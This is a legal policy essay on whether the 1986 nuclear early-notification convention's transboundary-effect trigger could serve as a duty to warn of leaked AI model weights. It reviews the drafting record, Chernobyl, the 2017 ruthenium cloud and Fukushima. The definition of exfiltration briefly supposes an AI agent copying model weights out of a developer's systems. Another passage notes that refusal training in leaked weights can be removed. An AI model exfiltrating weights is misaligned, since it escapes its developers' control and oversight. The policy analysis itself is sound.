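# The Transboundary-Effect Test of the 1986 Early Notification Convention Applied to Leaks of AI Model Weights

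## The 1986 notification duty and what a leak of model weights is

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires states to warn one another of an accident only where radioactive material may cross a border and matter for safety on the other side. AI model weights are the numbers a developer obtains by training a model. They are enough to run the model with modest software, so a leak from a company in one country may lead to harm in others. Someone drafting a duty to warn of such leaks could adopt the 1986 test, but a digital copy can be sent easily and cheaply to any country.

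The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) traces the convention and a companion treaty on emergency assistance to the Chernobyl accident. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident only two days later, after monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. By then, other governments had lost time they could have used to test milk or tell people to stay indoors. The IAEA's General Conference adopted the convention in Vienna on 26 September. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway consented to be bound the same day, which was enough to bring it into force on 27 October.

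The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's status page, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, lists 136 parties: 132 states and four organisations (Euratom, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization). The latest to join is Kyrgyzstan, for which the treaty took effect on 17 October 2025, according to the page of the same name in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The United States and China, home to most developers of the largest AI models, are both parties.

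### The five conditions of Article 1

The convention's trigger, the condition that obliges a state to notify, is a single sentence in Article 1. In the authentic English version, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), that sentence contains five conditions.

1. There is an accident. The text has "any accident" and no definition of the word.
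2. The accident involves a listed facility or activity of the state itself, or of persons or companies under its jurisdiction or control. The list has six entries: nuclear reactors "wherever located"; fuel-cycle facilities; radioactive waste management facilities; the transport and storage of nuclear fuel or waste; the handling of radioisotopes for agriculture, industry, medicine and research; and radioisotopes that power space objects. Nuclear weapons are not on it.
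3. A release of radioactive material "occurs or is likely to occur".
4. The release "has resulted or may result" in material crossing an international border.
5. The release that crosses "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

All five conditions must hold at once, but they require different degrees of likelihood, which a drafter should probably look at first. The release must be at least likely, while its crossing a border and its significance abroad need only be possible. A source state (the state with jurisdiction over the facility or company from which the release came) therefore cannot wait for its neighbours' instruments to confirm that the release has reached them before giving notice. On a strict reading, however, it need not give notice while the release itself is merely possible.

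The conditions in Article 1 set no numerical threshold for radiation dose, quantity of material, distance from the border or probability, and the convention has no article of definitions. The source state decides for itself whether they are met, in the first hours and with whatever it knows. Article 11 provides for arbitration or the International Court of Justice if parties later disagree over how to read the text, but a party may opt out, and many have, including China, France, India and Israel.

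### What the source state then owes

Article 2 sets two duties with different timing. The source state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that "are or may be physically affected", giving the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It can notify those states directly or through the IAEA. It must also "promptly" give them any information it has that would help them limit the radiological consequences. Article 2 doesn't set a limit in hours for either duty.

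The effect test settles both whether a state must send a warning and who receives it, so a government that finds Article 1 satisfied has already identified at least one state to notify. The word "physically" appears only in the rule on who must be warned, not in Article 1. It suits fallout on a field but suits a computer file badly, because a file's arrival in a country changes nothing there until somebody runs it.

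Under Article 4 the IAEA must forward the notice forthwith to all parties, all its member states, any other state that may be physically affected and the relevant international organisations. It sends the fuller information only to those that request it. The selection of addressees under Article 2 therefore lasts only until the IAEA forwards the notice, so in practice the trigger determines whether anyone gets a notice.

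Article 5 lists eight kinds of data for that fuller information. They are the time and nature of the accident; the facility involved; the cause; the quantity, composition and effective height of the release; current and forecast weather and water conditions; monitoring results; protective measures off the site; and the release's predicted behaviour over time. The source state has to provide only the data it has at the time, and must add to it at appropriate intervals. Recipients may use the information freely unless the source state gave it in confidence. Much of the list exists so that a neighbour can work out where the material will go and how much will arrive. A notice about leaked weights could include close equivalents for the time, the cause and the protective measures, but not for the weather and water conditions.

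Under Article 3, parties "may notify" accidents that do not meet the Article 1 test, with a view to minimising the radiological consequences. This is optional, though some states relied heavily on it. In a declaration reproduced by Verdragenbank, Egypt read Articles 1 and 2 in the light of statements by the five nuclear-weapon states that they would voluntarily report accidents outside Article 1 that might have radiological effects across borders. India called the convention defective because it left out nuclear weapons and weapon tests, but said it was ratifying anyway in view of those assurances.

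### Effects, events and actions

Article 1 has an effect-based trigger, so the duty to notify depends on actual or possible consequences in another state. At least two other kinds of trigger are possible. An event-based trigger applies when a defined event happens, whatever its consequences. An action-based trigger applies when the source state takes protective measures at home.

When Italy ratified the Convention in 1990, it declared the clauses of Article 1 unsatisfactory and said that states should notify every accident, including those whose consequences stay within one country. The European Community instead tied notification to government action in Council Decision 87/600 of December 1987. According to EUmonitor's *Early exchange of information in the event of a radiological emergency*, a member state must notify the Commission, and the member states that are or may be affected, whenever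 it decides on widespread measures to protect the public in a radiological emergency. The decision's preamble, reproduced on EUR-Lex (the EU's legal database), leaves obligations under other treaties unchanged. A Community government could therefore owe a notice under the Convention, the decision, or both.

Suppose a little radioactive iodine escapes from an inland plant 500 kilometres from the nearest border, and the government evacuates several nearby towns as a precaution. The Italian rule requires the government to notify because there has been an accident. The Community's rule also requires it to notify, provided the evacuation counts as widespread. Article 1 probably does not, because too little iodine would reach another country to matter. If the plant were ten kilometres from the border, all three would require notification.

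To apply an event-based trigger, the official on duty also has to establish what happened at the plant, and to apply an action-based trigger, what the government has decided. The source state already has both facts. An effect-based trigger requires a forecast about another state's territory. In the nuclear case, the official can use distance and the weather to make that forecast.

### What model weights are

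A large AI model is stored as a set of files containing a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer sets them by training, in which a program adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well on enormous amounts of data. Training the largest models can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, but running a finished model takes a tiny fraction of that computation. Running it requires the weights, a small file describing how the model arranges them, another file for converting text into numbers and back, and software that anyone can download for free. A thief who got only the weights would have to reconstruct some of the rest, although the dimensions of the number tables reveal much of the design.

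A copy of a model's weights is the same list of numbers as the original, so on suitable hardware it gives the same answers, apart from tiny rounding differences. Everyone who receives leaked weights therefore has the whole model. This differs from a radioactive release, in which a fixed amount of material thins out as it travels and decays with time, so each place downwind receives only part of it. The developer's own copy stays in place, which is one reason a theft can go unnoticed, and nobody can recall the leaked copies.

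A leaked copy can be more dangerous than the original. A developer that serves a model over the internet can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but these controls run on the developer's own servers and do not apply to a copy run elsewhere. The developer may also have trained the model to refuse harmful requests. A copy retains this behavior, but whoever holds it can usually remove the behavior with a modest amount of further training.

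One trillion parameters is a plausible size for a large model. At one byte each, they take up 10¹² bytes (1 terabyte), or 8 × 10¹² bits. An internet link of 1 gigabit per second carries 10⁹ bits each second, so copying the weights over it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

| Storage per parameter | File size | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
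| 2 bytes | 2 TB | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 byte | 1 TB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| ½ byte | 0.5 TB | 11 hours | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |

File sizes vary because developers and users often shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, with some loss of quality. If every holder of the one-terabyte file passed it to one new holder at 1 gigabit per second, ten rounds would take about 22 hours and leave 1,024 copies. A developer can slow the initial leak by limiting how fast data may leave its systems. At a cap of 1 megabit per second, the same file would take about three months to leave, but the cap would not slow further copying once one complete copy was outside.

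Storing the file is easier than running the model. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs about a terabyte of fast memory. A server with eight top-end AI chips can just about provide that, though comfortable use takes more. Most individuals cannot afford to buy such a server, but companies, governments and well-funded criminal groups can buy or rent one.

### Theft, mistakes and publication

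For the purposes of a duty to warn, a leak is any loss of exclusive control over model weights, whether by theft, insider disclosure or mistake. Exfiltration is narrower and means the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's systems by an outside hacker, an employee or conceivably an AI agent with access to the files. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download.

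These routes differ in who learns of the leak. After a theft, the only stolen copy may be held by someone with every reason to keep quiet, and the developer may find out late or never. After a mistake, such as an engineer leaving a storage folder open to the public for a week, the developer may know exactly what was exposed but not whether anyone took it. Insider disclosure has tended to be more public. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The largest of those models had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which would take some 17 minutes to transfer over the 1-gigabit link. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral put a compressed version of a Mistral model online, as Mistral's chief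 executive confirmed.

Publishing model weights makes the same kind of file available to the people who would get it through a leak, and to others as well. But the developer intends and announces the publication, so other governments would learn nothing new from a warning that the weights are out. It therefore makes sense to exclude publication from the definition of a leak, even though a published model can do whatever an equally capable stolen one can.

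The word "accident" fits leaks of model weights poorly. Leaving a folder open is an accident in the ordinary sense, but theft and leaks by insiders are deliberate, and theft is presumably what governments would most want to hear about. A drafter can replace "accident" with "leak", and the list of reactors and fuel-cycle plants with a list of AI developers or of models above some size. The rest of Article 1 is harder to adapt, because it was written for material that becomes diluted as it spreads and reaches some countries but not others. This raises the question of which of the five conditions still apply when the thing released is a copy.

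## Why the drafters of 1986 chose a test based on effects abroad

Knowing why the drafters included each condition of Article 1 makes it easier to decide which ones to keep for leaked weights. The best evidence is the file that the Board of Governors sent to the General Conference in September 1986, the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). It contains the draft treaty, five texts on scope that failed to win agreement, and a summary of the delegations' statements on the last day. Experts from 62 states had met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August under a Dutch ambassador, L.H.J.B. van Gorkom. Most of the bargaining took place in a working group whose debates are not in the file, so the arguments survive mainly in closing statements where delegates explained what they had given up.

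No delegate argued at length in those statements for making notice depend on effects abroad. Before the experts met, the Board had already asked for an agreement on accidents "with possible transboundary effects", and some experts used that mandate to resist anything wider. Australia's expert also gave the idea a legal basis. He said the treaty built on states' existing responsibility, recorded in the Stockholm Declaration of 1972, to ensure that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states. If that is the basis, an accident with no effects abroad is largely the source state's own concern.

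### The guidelines of 1985

The wording also had a predecessor in the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), known by its document number, INFCIRC/321. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, several governments wanted a treaty on nuclear emergencies. Member states expected a treaty to take years, so they settled for advisory texts first, according to three IAEA lawyers writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). Experts from 19 states, including the Soviet Union, the United States and Argentina, met in May 1984 and produced the guidelines.

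The guidelines use words close to those of Article 1. They define a reportable event as an actual or potential release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The experts of 1986 added "for another State". They also required that the release have happened or be likely, so a merely potential release was no longer enough. If a reactor is in trouble and its operators expect to contain the damage, the guidelines call for a warning, but Article 1 arguably does not.

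The 1984 group also supplied a practical rule that has no equivalent in the convention. It assumes that each plant has an emergency plan that sorts emergencies into categories. If the plan has led to an alert to authorities outside the plant, and the plant's emergency planning zone (the area for which those authorities prepare protective measures in advance) crosses a border, the neighbouring state must be told "forthwith". The official on duty does not have to forecast effects on the neighbour's territory, because planners did so when they drew the zone. The group expected these notices usually to go out before anyone needed to shelter or evacuate.

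Argentina's expert told the final session he regretted that the convention did not reflect all the recommendations in the guidelines. He wanted technical committees to keep working until states could put the chapters on reportable events and joint planning into practice. He also said Article 1's description of an accident was inaccurate, inconsistent with the IAEA's safety publications, and too narrow to cover every accident that needed a warning.

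He had a point about precision, but the practical rule alone would not have required anyone to be notified about Chernobyl. In 1986 the plant was more than 400 kilometres from the nearest foreign border, and planning zones usually reach a few tens of kilometres. The rule was meant for neighbours with a reactor near the frontier. Only the general definition could cover effects as far away as Sweden, but using it required somebody to judge effects abroad during the accident.

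### The texts that failed

The rejected proposals differ from Article 1 on two easily confused questions: which accidents count, and whether there must be a possible effect in another state.

| Text | Accidents that count | Possible effect abroad needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1 as adopted | Those at listed facilities, military reactors included | Yes |
| Italy, early amendment | Those causing a significant release | No |
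| Austria, Italy and Switzerland | Those at any facility or activity under the state's jurisdiction | No |
| Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain | Every nuclear accident or radiological emergency | Yes |
| Iran alone | Every nuclear incident, naming weapons and weapon tests | Yes |

Only Italy, Switzerland and Austria objected to the effect test itself. The much larger group that wanted "full scope" kept the test and extended it to harm in areas that belong to no state. Someone drafting a duty about model weights must therefore make two separate choices, which incidents to cover and what triggers the duty. The 1986 record contains far more on the first than on the second.

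### Italy and the state that judges its own case

Italy's expert argued that the purpose of a warning is to give other governments time to prepare countermeasures, and that in an emergency neither events nor people can be relied on to follow the plan. He therefore held that the duty to notify should last until it was clear that the accident would not affect other states. This is logically close to Article 1, since an effect that nobody has ruled out remains possible. The two differ when an official does not know whether other states will be affected, because the Italian approach requires him to send the notice.

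The Italian expert objected mainly to letting the state where an accident happened decide whether the duty to notify applied. He could not accept a text that limited the duty to accidents which that state judged to have both effects across the border and radiological significance there. He refused to join the consensus on scope and reserved Italy's position until September. The Dutch expert joined the consensus but made much the same observation. He said the words "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" contained two uncertain elements, what counts as significant and how likely it is that another state will actually be affected, and that both were left at first to the source state.

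The United States expert welcomed the fact that responsibility for reporting clearly lay with the state best informed about the accident, because overlapping duties among several states might cause confusion in a crisis. That is a good reason for having the source state send the notice, but a weaker one for letting it decide whether a notice is due. A treaty can require the source state to send the notice while leaving it very little discretion over whether one is due.

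Italy's own rule would also have required judgement, because somebody at the plant would still have had to decide whether the release was significant. But instruments on the site measure a release, and investigators can check the figures afterwards. A forecast of the effects in another country, made in the first hours, can turn out badly wrong without the government having broken the treaty, especially when nobody has defined "significant".

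Italy offered its joint text with Austria and Switzerland as a compromise, but it was clumsily drafted. It would require notice if a release occurs or is likely, if emergency measures are taken to protect the state's own population, if a release across a border is possible, or if a release could "otherwise" be significant. Read literally, the first condition is enough, so any escape of radioactive material from any facility, however small, would require notice, and the other conditions would be redundant. Some experts opposed the text as outside the Board's mandate. Italy's expert replied that the Board's phrase had mentioned transboundary effects but not their significance. That is correct, but it is a weak defense of a text that does not require transboundary effects either.

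### Switzerland and protective measures at home

The Swiss expert accepted the compromise but recorded three concerns, two of them about the trigger. He thought the threshold came too late to count as early warning. He described it as an actual release of radioactivity into the affected state, which is stricter than the text, because Article 1 also covers a release that "may" cross the border. He proposed instead requiring notice of any accident that had led the source state to take radiological protection measures for its own population. Other governments could then prepare their monitoring before the wind turned and correct misleading press reports. He thought prompt notice would also help the source state protect its tourist trade and exports.

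Soviet authorities evacuated Pripyat, the town next to the Chernobyl plant, on the afternoon of 27 April 1986, about a day before Moscow acknowledged the accident. The Swiss trigger would have required notice on the 27th and the Italian one on the 26th. Article 1 should also have required it on the 26th, but a government inclined to wait could have told itself that the fallout would not reach another country.

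An action-based trigger has its own weaknesses. The 1984 group expected a notice based on emergency categories to go out before protective measures began, so a notice that waits for those measures comes later than it would under the guidelines. Tying notice to protective measures also gives a government that wants to keep an accident quiet another reason to delay an evacuation.

The Dutch expert suggested a way to keep the advantage without a separate trigger. He argued that an accident serious enough to set off an extensive response outside the plant was *ipso facto* one with possible significant effects for other states. He would have liked Article 1 to say so, because that would have introduced "a degree of objectivity". He then stated for the record that, after the discussions, he took this to be implicit in the text. No later speaker that day contradicted him, and treaty law allows an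 interpreter to consult preparatory work when a text is ambiguous. But the Swiss expert had sat through the same discussions and evidently did not think that his own proposal was already in the text.

### Weapons, and the compromise in Article 3

A dispute over whether to cover nuclear weapons nearly prevented agreement on the draft. India's expert made the sharpest case for full scope, which would have included them, arguing that if weapons accidents were as unlikely as the weapons' owners maintained, the owners would have almost nothing to report and no reason to refuse. The expert added that secrecy was not at issue, since states wanted only immediate notice that an accident had happened. Iran's expert pointed to public alarm about all radioactive releases, whatever their source, and said that two countries had blocked every full-scope text.

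The United States openly resisted covering nuclear weapons. It wanted the treaty to concentrate on reactors and fuel-cycle plants, which it considered the greatest risk to the public. It did not believe that weapons accidents or tests were hazardous enough to justify detailed obligations, and it also had national security reasons. Until the day before the final session, its expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons activities, explicit or implicit. He said throughout that his government would voluntarily report weapons accidents that had or might have effects across a border.

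By then, states had offered several compromises. Mexico suggested that, for accidents outside the list, states should merely agree not to act against the treaty's purposes, and India and six other states supported a similar formula. Spain proposed leaving some accidents to the discretion of the state concerned. The working group still could not agree. On the morning of 15 August, several experts, including Iran's, asked the chairman to try again, and he proposed the sentence that is now Article 3, under which states "may notify" other nuclear accidents.

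Article 1 covers military reactors, and the Swiss expert noted that no earlier multilateral treaty on nuclear safety had covered military facilities. But the compromise left notification under Article 3 optional. Japan's expert hoped that states would treat the article as a legal obligation, and Luxembourg's regretted that it was not one. The lawyer Berthold Moser, in a 1989 commentary reprinted by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, called the optional clause "a regrettable omission" and attributed it to the weapon states' refusal to submit their military sector to international rules.

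The promises on which Egypt and India relied also included the effect test. The United Kingdom's promise, printed in an IAEA circular of August 1989 that lists the parties' declarations, covers accidents to military facilities or equipment that "had or might have the consequence specified" in Article 1. The promise by China's Resident Representative to the IAEA (1986) covers other accidents that "might produce transboundary radiological effects". Neither the promises nor the treaty therefore covers a weapon accident without consequences abroad. France's expert added that, in his government's view, states had implicitly reserved the right to withhold information that might endanger their national security, a qualification that could apply to any accident.

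### Whether the IAEA ever defined significance

The other Swiss concern was the phrase "radiological safety significance". After Chernobyl, European governments had interpreted the principles and dose limits of the International Commission on Radiological Protection in very different ways, and the Swiss expert expected them to do the same with the new phrase. He asked the chairman to have the Board instruct the IAEA to work with the World Health Organization to clarify it in concrete and uniform terms. Canada, Portugal, Luxembourg and Austria also complained that the term or the threshold was undefined or imprecise, and Austria wanted a definition that would apply worldwide as soon as possible after adoption.

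In his summing-up, van Gorkom called the standardisation of terminology and measurements a high priority and said some proposals on thresholds and triggers might need further study. The General Conference adopted Article 1 the following month without a definition, and the parties have never amended it.

The IAEA does not appear to have produced the definition that Switzerland wanted. The closest text is probably the glossary of its 2002 safety requirements for emergencies, which describes a "significant transboundary release" in terms of doses or contamination abroad high enough to call for protective measures or food restrictions. The standard is usable, but it explains a different phrase in a different document, and Article 1 does not refer to it.

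Meanwhile, in September 1987, the IAEA secretariat told the Board that it would write a manual with practical information on when and how to invoke the convention. It issued the first version in January 1989. Its successor, the *Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication* (2012), sorts events at nuclear plants into emergency classes from "alert" to "general emergency" and gives a response procedure for each. This is close to what Argentina's expert had asked for. The state's official can begin with the condition of the plant, which its staff know far sooner than anyone knows the dose in a neighbouring country. But the manual is guidance, and the legal duty to notify still depends on the convention's undefined words.

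Sweden's expert regarded the convention as a rather general framework that interested countries could complete with bilateral or regional agreements containing "well-defined trigger levels". The United States considered the text fully adequate without such additions.

### Which objections apply to leaked weights

The dispute over nuclear weapons was about the list of sources. It is no reason to reject an effect-based trigger, since the full-scope states accepted one. A similar dispute would probably arise over AI models, because armed forces and intelligence agencies use them too, and governments may want to keep those models out of any binding duty. Article 3 offers a formula for excluding them, but it has the defect that Luxembourg pointed out.

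Italy's complaint that states judge for themselves whether to notify applies to any test based on effects abroad, and it is probably more serious for weights than for radiation. A government that wrongly kept quiet about a reactor accident risked being exposed by its neighbours' instruments, as the Soviet Union was by Swedish instruments in 1986. No instrument detects the arrival of a stolen file, so a source state that decides a leak is insignificant abroad may never be contradicted by a measurement. The company that lost the weights also has commercial reasons to encourage that decision.

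The Swiss evidence about uneven readings concerns only radiation, which is the easier case. Governments had a common unit of dose and an expert body that had recommended limits for decades, yet they still disagreed about limits for milk and vegetables. They have neither for the harm a leaked model might do. If the phrase "of significance for another State" were carried over without a definition, they would have even less basis for agreement.

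Italy's presumption in favour of notice would work differently for leaked model weights than for fallout. After a reactor accident, the release eventually stops and forecasts show that a particular country is out of danger, so the duty to warn that country lapses. With a copied file that point may never come, because a copy that has stayed on one machine for a year can still be sent anywhere the next day. An effect-based trigger that included the Italian presumption would therefore work in practice almost like an event-based one.

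Other parts of the 1986 debate depend on physical geography. Sweden's bilateral trigger levels make sense for a reactor because neighbouring governments can agree on a level for their shared border. Leaked weights have no such border, so an agreement between two states would leave out every other country the file might reach. For the same reason, the half of the 1985 rule that relies on planning zones has no counterpart for weights. The other half relies on the plant's own emergency categories, which might have a counterpart if developers classified their security incidents consistently.

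The word "accident" is less of an obstacle than it seems, because Australia's expert understood it to cover terrorist attacks and sabotage, and the IAEA's manual has recognised since its 2004 edition that emergencies can arise from deliberate acts.

Argentina also regretted the lack of an article requiring affected states to report the contamination they measured, so that others could track the release as it spread. The experts had left it out partly because two sets of information on the same accident might overlap. In that form, the article would be no use for leaked weights. But the first government to learn of a leak may well be one that finds the file on a server in its own territory, and Article 1 would not require that government to warn anyone.

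## How the effect test has worked in nuclear accidents since 1986

The drafters left "radiological safety significance" undefined and let the source state judge it first. Two later accidents have tested that arrangement. After three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, Japan kept other governments informed under the optional Article 3. In 2017 a cloud of radioactive ruthenium crossed most of Europe, and no government has accepted that the release came from its territory.

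### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan reported ruthenium-106 in the air. The isotope forms in nuclear fuel, and air monitors do not normally find it. Within days 27 other European countries had detected it, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019). The IAEA asked all its member states for their readings and collected about 400. The highest, from Romania on 30 September, was 0.15 becquerels per cubic metre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). That is a small amount, but a great deal must have escaped for so many countries to detect it. Estimates of the total range from 100 trillion to 300 trillion becquerels.

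Nobody claimed the release, so scientists worked backwards from the measurements. The French radiation protection institute, IRSN (2018), laid a grid of 720 possible release points over Europe and western Russia. For each point, it calculated the release that would best fit 368 readings from 161 stations, given the weather at the time. It then checked what share of the readings each calculated release matched to within a factor of two. Releases from points between the Volga and the Urals matched more than 40 percent of the readings, while those from western Europe matched fewer than 20 percent. The heaviest fallout on the ground was also in the southern Urals, reaching 343 becquerels per square metre at Metlino, compared with 78 in Kraków and 20 in Stockholm.

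A few stations also found traces of ruthenium-103, which decays almost ten times as fast as ruthenium-106. The ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 therefore falls after fuel leaves the reactor, and IRSN estimated that this fuel had been out for about two years. A study that Physics Today reported in 2019 estimated about a year and a half, and a release of about 250 terabecquerels. Most reprocessing plants wait at least four years before handling spent fuel, but Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals, had agreed to make a very strong cerium-144 source for a physics experiment in Italy. Cerium-144 decays quickly, so a source that strong required unusually fresh fuel.

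Rosatom, the Russian state corporation that oversees Mayak, replied that experts had found no evidence that the ruthenium came from the site. Russia's nuclear regulator had inspected Mayak and Dimitrovgrad, a second site in the suspected area. According to IRSN's *Detection in October 2017 of Ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2018), the regulator reported no incident at either site between August and November.

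The nuclear safety institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences then set up a commission of inquiry with experts from Russia and six other European countries. At its first meeting, in January 2018, the members agreed that about 100 terabecquerels of ruthenium had been in the air and that it posed no health hazard anywhere it was detected. They also agreed that the data did not yet show where it came from, according to the German radiation protection office's *International Commission reviews release of ruthenium-106*. A French official who attended the next meeting, in April, told Physics Today that all the foreign members placed the source in the Mayak region and that the Russian members disagreed. European regulators asked to take measurements on site but did not receive a positive answer, according to ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*.

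### Whether Article 1 required a notice

*Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, a notice the French nuclear regulator ASN published after the episode, observed that no country had told the IAEA it was the origin, "as required by the 1986 convention". That probably overstates what the convention required. If the ruthenium came from Mayak, it came from a reprocessing plant, which is a fuel-cycle facility. It also crossed borders, and an escape of that size is hard to call anything but an accident. The doubt is about the remaining condition, that the release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

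Judged by the measurements, the 2017 ruthenium-106 cloud was not of radiological safety significance for other States. IRSN calculated that an adult who breathed air containing 1 becquerel of ruthenium-106 per cubic metre for a year would receive 0.5 millisieverts, half the recommended annual limit for the public. At the peak concentration measured in Romania, the yearly dose would be 0.075 millisieverts. The cloud stayed over a typical station for about two days, so the actual dose was nearer 0.075 × 2/365, or 0.0004 millisieverts, about 1/2,400 of the limit. ASN found no consequences for health in France or other European countries, and no reason for systematic checks on food from the southern Urals. The IAEA's 2002 glossary sets the threshold at protective measures or food restrictions abroad, and the cloud fell far short of that.

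But Article 1 is about what could happen, and an official at the plant in late September did not have those readings. According to ASN's notice, food may have exceeded European contamination limits within a few tens of kilometres of the source, and Mayak is roughly 200 kilometres from the border with Kazakhstan. An official who knew how much had escaped could therefore have forecast, in good faith, that nothing significant would reach another country, unless perhaps rain was likely to wash the cloud out over Kazakh farmland. Without that knowledge, the official could not have done so, which is why the case for a breach is strongest in the first hours and weakens as the estimates improve.

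A serious accident can therefore fall outside the treaty. The French official told Physics Today that the release probably deserved level 4 or 5 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs to 7. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was rated 5. The IAEA encourages states to share information about events above level 2, but it does not rate an event until the state concerned reports it.

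Russia denied that there had been a release, rather than arguing that its effects abroad were insignificant. Italy's event-based rule would have removed the argument over significance, but a government can evade that rule just as easily by denying the event.

A notice would still have been useful. The cloud reached Romania on 29 September, about three days after the heaviest fallout near Mayak, so other governments could have known what was coming and how little of it there was. Instead, they had to rule out a reactor accident themselves.

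### What Japan notified after Fukushima

| Time on 11 March 2011 (UTC; Japan is nine hours ahead) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:46 | The earthquake strikes |
| 06:42 | The operator tells Japanese officials that Fukushima Daiichi has lost power; the IAEA's seismic centre alerts its duty manager to possible damage at four plants |
| 07:21 | The IAEA reaches Japan's nuclear regulator |
| 08:45 | Japan's first message arrives and mentions only another plant, Onagawa |
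| 09:39 | The IAEA asks weather centres to model a possible release from Fukushima Daiichi |
| 09:45 | Japan's second message names Fukushima Daiichi |
| 11:50 | Fukushima Prefecture orders people within 2 kilometres to leave |
| 12:23 | The national government extends the evacuation to 3 kilometres |

The time of the operator's report comes from Callen and Homma's timeline of the emergency, and the other entries come from the IAEA. Japanese officials therefore knew of the power loss about three hours before the IAEA received a message naming the plant. Stephen Burns (2022), in a chapter of *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law*, says Japan made first contact, but according to the IAEA's log, the agency's duty manager did. The IAEA described the early difficulties as practical. Much of the first information was press releases in Japanese, and the regulator seemed unfamiliar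 with the reporting procedures.

The IAEA (2011) recorded in a footnote that Japan had provided its information on the Fukushima accident "in accordance with Article 3", which covers accidents outside Article 1. The choice implies that the worst reactor accident since Chernobyl could not have been significant for radiological safety in another state. The IAEA did not explain the choice, but hindsight supports it to some extent. Burns reports no significant releases outside Japan. The nearest other countries are hundreds of kilometres from the plant, and the prevailing winds blow out over the Pacific. On the evening of 11 March, though, with reactor cooling failing, nobody could have ruled out significant effects abroad. The same accident in central Europe would have met the test immediately.

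Japan's choice to report under Article 3 instead of Article 2 made little practical difference, because it sent the IAEA more than 950 messages in under three months. The legal difference was greater, because the list of data in Article 5 and the duty in Article 6 to answer an affected state's questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, apply only to information due under Article 2. Under Article 3, Japan could have stopped reporting at any time.

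About 40 IAEA member states were concerned enough about the accident to screen passengers, food or goods arriving from Japan. It is doubtful that this satisfies Article 1, because the treaty is about a release that crosses the border, and ships and aircraft carried those goods.

### Forecasts that came too late

Fukushima also showed that any test that depends on a forecast can fail when the data for the forecast are unavailable. Japan's emergency plans relied on a computer system that projects radiation doses to the public. The system needed an estimate of the release, and after the power loss nobody could supply one. According to the IAEA, officials based evacuation decisions on the condition of the plant instead. The IAEA's standards already recommended this for the first urgent decisions.

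The international forecasts were no faster. The weather centres' first results went up on the IAEA's restricted website at 17:05 UTC on 12 March, more than 31 hours after the request and about ten hours after the explosion at Unit 1. The standard runs assumed a nominal release of one unit, so they showed where material would travel but not how much would arrive. Officials knew the state of the plant within an hour of the earthquake, but a government that waited for evidence of significance abroad would have missed the whole period in which Article 2 expects it to notify "forthwith".

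A trigger tied to protective measures at home, like the one Switzerland proposed in 1986, would also have come about two hours after Japan's message.

Outsiders cannot easily establish whether any state has ever formally invoked Article 2, because the IAEA circulates emergency messages through a website that only official contact points can open. Neither Fukushima nor the ruthenium release produced an Article 2 notice, but a state might have sent one about a small accident near a border without outsiders hearing of it.

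### Rules that partly fill the gap

In the IAEA's emergency classes, an "alert" calls for staff to assess and limit a problem at the facility. The intermediate classes call for protection on the site and, as severity rises, in its vicinity. A "general emergency" involves an actual release, or a substantial risk of one, that calls for urgent protective measures off the site. An operator can prepare the criteria in advance, using conditions its staff can observe, such as a loss of cooling. Under the manual in force in 2011, the IAEA would respond to a general emergency by passing on the notice, offering help, asking states that might be affected for information and distributing later reports.

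The IAEA's safety requirements for emergencies, issued in 2002 and revised in 2015, define a wider category. A "transnational emergency" is one "of actual, potential or perceived radiological significance for more than one State". Examples include a general emergency that could lead to a significant release across a border, serious disruption of international trade or travel, and great public concern in more than one country. Another is the loss or theft of a dangerous radioactive source that someone may have taken abroad. This is the closest example in the nuclear rules to a stolen file of model weights, because it depends on where the source might be and requires no release.

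Because of the word "perceived", officials do not have to show that the public's fear is justified, which avoids most of the argument about thresholds. It also makes the category so broad that a government could be expected to notify because of a rumour. That is tolerable for a warning that takes little effort, but it would be a poor basis for penalties.

The same requirements also give the role of notifying state to the first state that finds evidence of such an emergency, such as unexplained radioactivity in the air. In 2017 that would have been Italy or another country with early readings. This partly provides the reporting duty whose absence Argentina regretted in 1986. But states choose whether to adopt IAEA standards, so the definition cannot create a legal duty that Article 1 leaves out.

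The European Community's Decision 87/600, which is binding on its members, applies when a government takes widespread protective measures in response to one of its listed causes. These include an accident with an actual or likely "significant release" and the detection, inside or outside the country, of abnormal radioactivity likely to harm public health in that country. The decision does not define "significant" either, but this matters little because a government that is evacuating people would find it hard to argue that the release is insignificant. The decision also asks governments to announce such measures in advance as far as possible. Member states that receive a notice must report the measures they take and the radioactivity they record.

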